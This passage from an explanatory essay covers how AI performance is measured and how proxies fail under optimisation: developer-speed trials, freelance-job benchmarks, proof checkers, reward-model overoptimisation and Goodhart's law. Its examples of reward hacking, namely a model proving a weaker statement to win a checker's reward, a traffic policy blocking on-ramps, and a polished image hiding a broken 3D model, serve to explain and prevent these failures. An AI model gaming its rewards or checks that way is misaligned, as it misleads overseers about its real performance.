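The "clock" in this trial was a log in which the programmers recorded how long they spent on each task. The researchers checked it against screen recordings. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% according to the logs and 25% according to the recordings. The programmers were therefore accurate about each task but wrong about the overall effect of AI. This can happen because a programmer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never finds out how long the alternative would have taken.

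The measured times should override the programmers' impressions, since speed is a question of fact. But the programmers weren't necessarily wrong to like the tools. Some said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using the AI code editor after the trial. Becker and colleagues also warn against generalising from large, mature projects that the programmers already knew very well.

METR (2026) reports a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and a wider range of projects:

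| Programmers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning from the first (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The newer figures point towards a speedup, but both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden.

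Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest, saving her 25% of her time overall. If she submits only the five that AI wouldn't speed up, the trial will find no effect. The measurements can be accurate even though the sample is misleading, as when doctors order biopsies only for suspicious scans.

The timings had become less trustworthy too. Some programmers now worked on something else while an AI agent finished a task, so they found it hard to say how long the task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, and that METR's figures understate the effect. The programmers' impressions can't replace reliable timings, because they were so wrong in the first trial. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that participants can't choose.

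### Freelance jobs judged by people

For a lot of paid work, nobody knows how to write a test. The Remote Labor Index measures how well AI agents do real freelance jobs, including design, architecture, video and data analysis. One job is to make a one-minute animated advertisement that builds trust in a tree-care company. The index has 240 jobs, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. Scale, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety, says the median job takes a professional about 11.5 hours and pays about $200.

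People compare each piece of AI work with what a paid professional delivered for the same job. The main score is the share of jobs where they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 of the 240 jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, or 38 jobs. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, equivalent to 99 jobs.

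This is a very large improvement in just over a year, though some of it may come from how the agents were tested rather than from the models. For the July results, the testers gave each agent up to 24 hours per job and more than 30 professional programs. They also had a second agent criticise its drafts so that it could revise them.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent's cut-off so that four earlier systems got about the same combined score as the 3.3% people had given them. The agent then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from people, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the systems in nearly the right order, but its scores were unreliable outside the range used to set the cut-off.

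One job shows why the judging is hard. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice. People who looked only at the picture would probably have been fooled, like those who rewarded a robot hand for seeming to grasp an object. Human verdicts are useful here because the evaluators can inspect the files and compare them with a professional's work. But the evaluators are standing in for the client, whose taste might differ from theirs.

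### What a proof checker leaves to people

Mathematics has the strictest checks. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that takes a proof written in a formal language, where every statement has one exact meaning, and checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from something already proved. A human reader may miss a gap because the argument sounds right, but Lean rejects a proof with a missing step. Users can also list the axioms a proof depends on to see whether the author has added any.

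A proof checker is an excellent source of rewards for training. It also makes very long AI-written proofs usable, since nobody has to read every line to trust the result. Anthropic reports that its newest models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. When Andrew Wiles first announced a proof in 1993, reviewers found a gap that took about a year to repair.

The theorem says that if n is a whole number above 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

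aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

Someone still has to check that the formal version has the same meaning as the original. Some mistakes would soon be noticed because they make the statement false, so nobody could prove it. If the author forgot the word "positive", for example, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ would be a counterexample. Lean's ordinary subtraction for natural numbers can also cause mistakes, because it never goes below zero, so 2 − 8 gives 0. If the author wrote that aⁿ + bⁿ − cⁿ is never 0, the statement would be false, since 1³ + 1³ − 2³ comes out as 0.

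It is worse when a mistake makes the statement easier to prove. Suppose the author writes that for any positive a, b and c, there is *some* exponent above 2 for which the equation fails. This differs from the theorem by little more than a word, but it takes only a few lines to prove. Dividing the equation by cⁿ gives

(a/c)ⁿ + (b/c)ⁿ = 1

Both fractions must be below 1, so the left side shrinks as n grows, and the equation can hold for at most one exponent. Lean would correctly accept this proof, but it wouldn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

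If a model writes both the formal statement and the proof during training, and is rewarded whenever the checker accepts them, it gets the same reward for proving an easier statement as for proving the right one. Developers can avoid this by setting the statement in advance or by having someone compare it with the original question.

For Fermat's theorem, the comparison is easy because the statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. The known proof relies on much more advanced objects such as elliptic curves, but a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true needn't check how the proof defines them. If the checker accepts the proof of the final statement without extra axioms, the theorem follows. When a theorem is about elliptic curves, the reader also has to check their definition, which takes an expert.

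Programmers face the same problem when they prove that software works. To prove that a program sorts a list, someone must first write down what sorting means. The definition must require the output to be in increasing order and to contain exactly the same items as the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would meet the definition. Given such a definition, a proof checker can establish that a program sorts every possible list by price, but only the customer can say whether the list should have been sorted by date.

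## How can one decide which target should yield, and check the choice?

A customer is the final authority on how she wants a list sorted. But many conflicts between human judgments and instrument measurements concern facts that either could get wrong. In those cases, the choice depends on which source is usually closer to the truth and whether it will stay close once a program has trained on it.

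### Bias and noise

Bias is an error that pushes every answer the same way, like a scale that always reads a kilogram heavy. Noise is an error that varies at random from one answer to the next. If noise stands for the standard deviation of the random errors, then on average

squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose an instrument has a bias of 0.3 and a noise of 0.1. Its squared error is 0.09 + 0.01, or 0.10. A single judge with no bias but a noise of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.36. Averaging n independent judges divides the noise part by n, so three judges have a squared error of 0.12 and four have 0.09. The instrument's reading should therefore take precedence over a single judge's, but it should yield to the average of four judges, which is slightly more accurate.

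If n judges all share a bias of 0.4, their squared error is 0.16 + 0.36/n. This never falls below 0.16, so no number of judges can be more accurate than the instrument. The people who wrongly thought a robot hand was grasping an object shared a bias because they all watched from the same angle. More evaluators wouldn't have helped, but lines that showed depth did.

Unbiased judges can also be used to correct the instrument. If they rate 100 items once each, the average difference between the instrument's readings and their ratings estimates the instrument's bias to within about 0.06. Subtracting this estimate from later readings cuts the squared error from 0.10 to about 0.014, far better than four judges, and requires no further ratings. This works only if the bias is about the same for every item.

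Disagreement among judges shows how noisy their judgments are, but not whether they share a bias. To find a shared bias, researchers need some items with independently known answers, such as recordings of people reading from a script. When human judgment partly defines a property, such as whether a room feels comfortable, suitable judges can't all be biased in this sense, though a panel can still be too small or made up of the wrong people.

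### What a correlation with noisy judges means

Developers often test a metric by how well it correlates with people's ratings. The psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 that noise lowers such correlations, an effect known as attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of metric × reliability of judges)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. Suppose the true quality of some recordings has a standard deviation of 0.8, and the noise in each judge's ratings has a standard deviation of 0.6. The variances are 0.64 and 0.36, so a judge's reliability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36), or 0.64. Even a perfect metric would correlate with that judge's ratings at √0.64, or 0.8. If a metric with negligible noise of its own correlates with the ratings at 0.6, its correlation with true quality is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75.

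Reliability also depends on which items people are judging. Among competition finalists, true quality might have a standard deviation of only 0.3. The same judge's reliability then falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36), or 0.2, and even a perfect metric would correlate with that judge's scores at only about 0.45. This may partly explain why predictors of speech quality look so poor at choosing between good programs. Averaging four judges would raise the limit on this correlation to about 0.71.

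The formula assumes that the judges' errors are random and unrelated to the metric's. If the judges and the metric both overrate fluent speech with the wrong words, this shared error will inflate their agreement. A metric trained on those judges' ratings is especially likely to have the same fault.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 Paul Meehl, who soon afterward co-wrote the paper on construct validity, published a book comparing experts' predictions about people with those of statistical formulas. He counted between 16 and 20 relevant studies, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

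*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a later analysis of many more studies of health and behaviour, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies and experts in 6 to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally good. The formulas' advantage held regardless of the task or the experts' experience.

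Noise is one likely reason, since an expert may weigh the same evidence differently from one day to the next, while a formula always weighs it the same way. Experts did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews, perhaps because a vivid impression led them to give too little weight to duller facts.

These studies compare ways of combining evidence, and some of that evidence can come from people. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) lists interviewers' ratings among the data a formula might use. A hospital could therefore ask doctors what they see in a scan and use a formula to combine their answers with the patient's age and test results.

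In these studies, an outcome, such as how a student did at college, determined which prediction was right. When people's judgment defines the right answer, there is no such outcome, so the results don't show that formulas should replace people everywhere. A formula might predict a panel's average rating of a phone call better than any single listener could, but if the panel hears the call and rates it differently, the prediction is wrong about how the call sounds to them.

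### Why agreement can vanish during training

A correlation describes the outputs used to measure it, but training produces new outputs and favours the highest-scoring ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a reward model has to be reliable on the kinds of output that training will favour. Accuracy on stored comparisons doesn't guarantee this reliability.

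Suppose a metric is accurate except on one output in 10,000, which it rates far too highly. A test on 500 outputs has a 95% chance of including none of these. If a program generates 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, it will pick an overrated one about 1% of the time. With the same metric and 10,000 candidates, it will do so 63% of the time.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a program controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The goal was to shorten everyone's total commute, but the program was trained to increase average speed, which goes with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic. The program learned to block the on-ramps, so that cars on the highway moved freely while those on the ramps stood still. Its score on the true goal, where higher is better, fell from −2.28 thousand to −57.38 thousand.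 A program trained directly on commute times scored −0.93 thousand.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the true gain. If gains are in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the target and the goal under ordinary behaviour, then

true gain ≥ (gain on the target − √(1 − r²) × D) / r

where D measures how far the trained program's situations differ from ordinary ones. Suppose r is 0.8, and a kind of situation that used to occur 1% of the time now occurs half the time. D is then about 4.9, so the target score must rise by about 3 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any real improvement.

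This suggests penalising D during training. At the best strength tested, the penalty brought the traffic score to −1.15 thousand, better than ordinary driving. A penalty like the one in RLHF, which compares only the choices a program makes and not the situations they lead to, did almost as well on traffic (−1.33 thousand). But in a simulation of insulin dosing, the penalty on D improved on the starting program and the RLHF-style penalty did not.

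*RewardBench 2* (2025), a set of tests for reward models, found that scores measured before training still helped to identify poor ones. But reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Some top-scoring reward models often didn't help when they had been built from a different starting model than the one being trained.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

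Manheim and Garrabrant divide the failures behind Goodhart's law into four kinds. In the simplest, regressional Goodhart, choosing the highest scores selects for lucky errors as well as real quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, which will miss many of the best. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* says it seems the easiest kind to beat, since one can estimate how much to discount a high score. Both can be true, because discounting the scores changes how good we expect the chosen candidates to be, not how good they are.

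In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The click that PESQ scored wrongly is a similar case, because the metric had worked on ordinary phone recordings.

Causal Goodhart happens when acting on a measurement changes what was measured. For instance, someone might choose a windmill site by its wind speeds, but enough windmills will slow the wind. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with other goals exploits the measure. For example, a competitor could add a signal that raises a speech program's predicted ratings without improving its sound.

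Telling these kinds apart matters because their remedies differ. Less noisy measurements reduce the regressional kind, but detecting a new regime requires tests on new outputs. For the causal kind, developers can experimentally raise the measure and check whether the goal improves too. Keeping the measure secret helps mainly against adversaries.

### How far should training go?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the benefit of training against a reward model rises and then falls. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for up to 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and tracked the score from the large model, which they called the gold score.

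They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, has the language model write n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. In the formulas they found, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the answers have moved from the starting model's:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

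Here α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly they wear off. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 (values chosen only for illustration), the first formula gives:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the benefit comes early, and adding answers beyond about 1,400 makes the result worse. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it up to 60,000. Regressional Goodhart with bell-curve errors would only slow the gains, so they attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, though fewer than about 2,000 comparisons helped little.

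These curves show how a small model drifts from a large one, rather than from a person. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the gap between people's labels and what people want, and give the robot hand as an example.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score.

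Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the amount of data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one:

best achievable gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. They tested the part about data with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The rule explained about 95 to 99% of the variation in the best gain, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model.

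If we ignore the constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the best achievable gain by only about 41%. Under the rule, the limit on training, K, should also grow with log M, so each tenfold increase in data raises it by the same small amount. A developer who trains past that limit risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The theory assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve, and nobody has yet tested the rule with human labels.

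### Using a metric and people together

If developers measure one property, have people judge another, and average the results, a good score on one can make up for a bad score on the other. Suppose program A preserves 90% of the words and listeners rate it 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, while program B preserves 70% and is rated 4.2. The ratings convert to 55% and 80% of the scale. B then scores higher on average, at 75% compared with 72.5% for A, even though it loses three times as many words.

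The developer can prevent this with a constraint, by setting a minimum of, say, 85% of the words and picking the program that listeners like best among those that meet it. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) recommends such limits because they remove the pressure to keep raising a score. He also warns that people tend to treat a limit as a target. For example, after regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines tried to schedule them as close to the cap as possible. Developers should therefore choose a minimum they would be satisfied with.

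Developers should also keep some metrics out of training. The PESQetarian's PESQ score looked excellent, and the problem became clear only when it was tested with POLQA, which it hadn't trained on. But a withheld metric loses its value if developers keep using it to choose between versions, because each choice favours versions that happen to score well on it, so they should save at least one for the final test. Manheim makes a similar point about secret metrics used to judge people, who can work out what is being measured by seeing who gets rewarded.

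Adding metrics doesn't help if they all share a weakness. As Manheim notes, testing students in more subjects won't stop them from cheating. He suggests that designers imagine how somebody could game a measure before they adopt it. Developers can also train a program to game the measure, then listen to or read what it produces.

Human judges can be gamed too, for instance through flattery by a person or a chatbot. Blind comparison removes one source of bias by having judges see or hear two versions in random order, without knowing which is new or who made it. If 60 out of 100 judges prefer the new version, the true share could be from about 50% to 69%, so a small test may not show which version people prefer.

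Finally, people should check what the system produces after training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that a high score from a reward model isn't enough and that developers also need human judgments they didn't use in training. The outputs being judged must be new, since old ones won't contain whatever tricks the system has learned.

Fresh judgments can also improve the next round of training. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, should raise the final gold score by β × d × log k. By this formula, going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

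Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried four rounds with small language models, again with a larger model supplying the labels. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero with enough training, but by the fourth it stayed positive. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The best results came from keeping all old comparisons and restarting each round from the original model. Models that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover. Developers should therefore keep earlier versions. Having one also allowed OpenAI to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update.

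### The phone call, step by step

Suppose a company wants to put noise-removing software on an emergency line. It could decide as follows.

1. **Separate the questions.** Whether the words survive is a matter of fact. Whether the call sounds clear depends on what people hear. How many lost words are acceptable is a norm.

2. **Choose who or what answers each one.** For the words, the company records people reading from a script, adds street noise and asks listeners to type what they hear. The script decides who is right. For the sound, it asks people like the operators who will take the calls. Those responsible for the emergency service set the limit on lost words, because they answer for the consequences.

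3. **Test the cheap substitute.** A speech recogniser can check far more calls than people can. In the transcription test by de Oliveira and colleagues, the best recogniser ranked the recordings as people did but got more of the noisy words right. That difference may vary between cleaning programs, so it wouldn't be safe to subtract the same amount everywhere. The company can use the recogniser to compare versions during development, but people should decide whether one is good enough.

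4. **Choose the training target.** Squared error is a sensible start, because people understood the most words from the program trained on it in that test. The company can also try adding a term for how natural the speech sounds. It keeps a second recogniser and all the listeners' ratings out of training.

5. **Set the limit before seeing the results.** A reasonable rule for an emergency line is that operators must understand at least as many words with the software as without it. All five programs in the transcription test would fail, however pleasant they sounded, and the company should leave the calls alone. For casual calls, where users can switch the software off, it might accept a minimum of 80%. Only the program trained on squared error, at 81.2%, would pass. If several had passed, a blind comparison could choose between them.

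6. **Check new calls for rare, serious errors.** If a program passes, people compare its output with the script on recordings that nobody has used before, looking for changed addresses and numbers. If they find none in 300 calls, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Bringing that down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 calls.

7. **Keep checking after release.** Real callers don't read from scripts, but the company can send test callers into busy streets to read new ones over the live system. If operators start to miss more words, it restores the previous version, adds the failed recordings to the training data and retrains from the original model.
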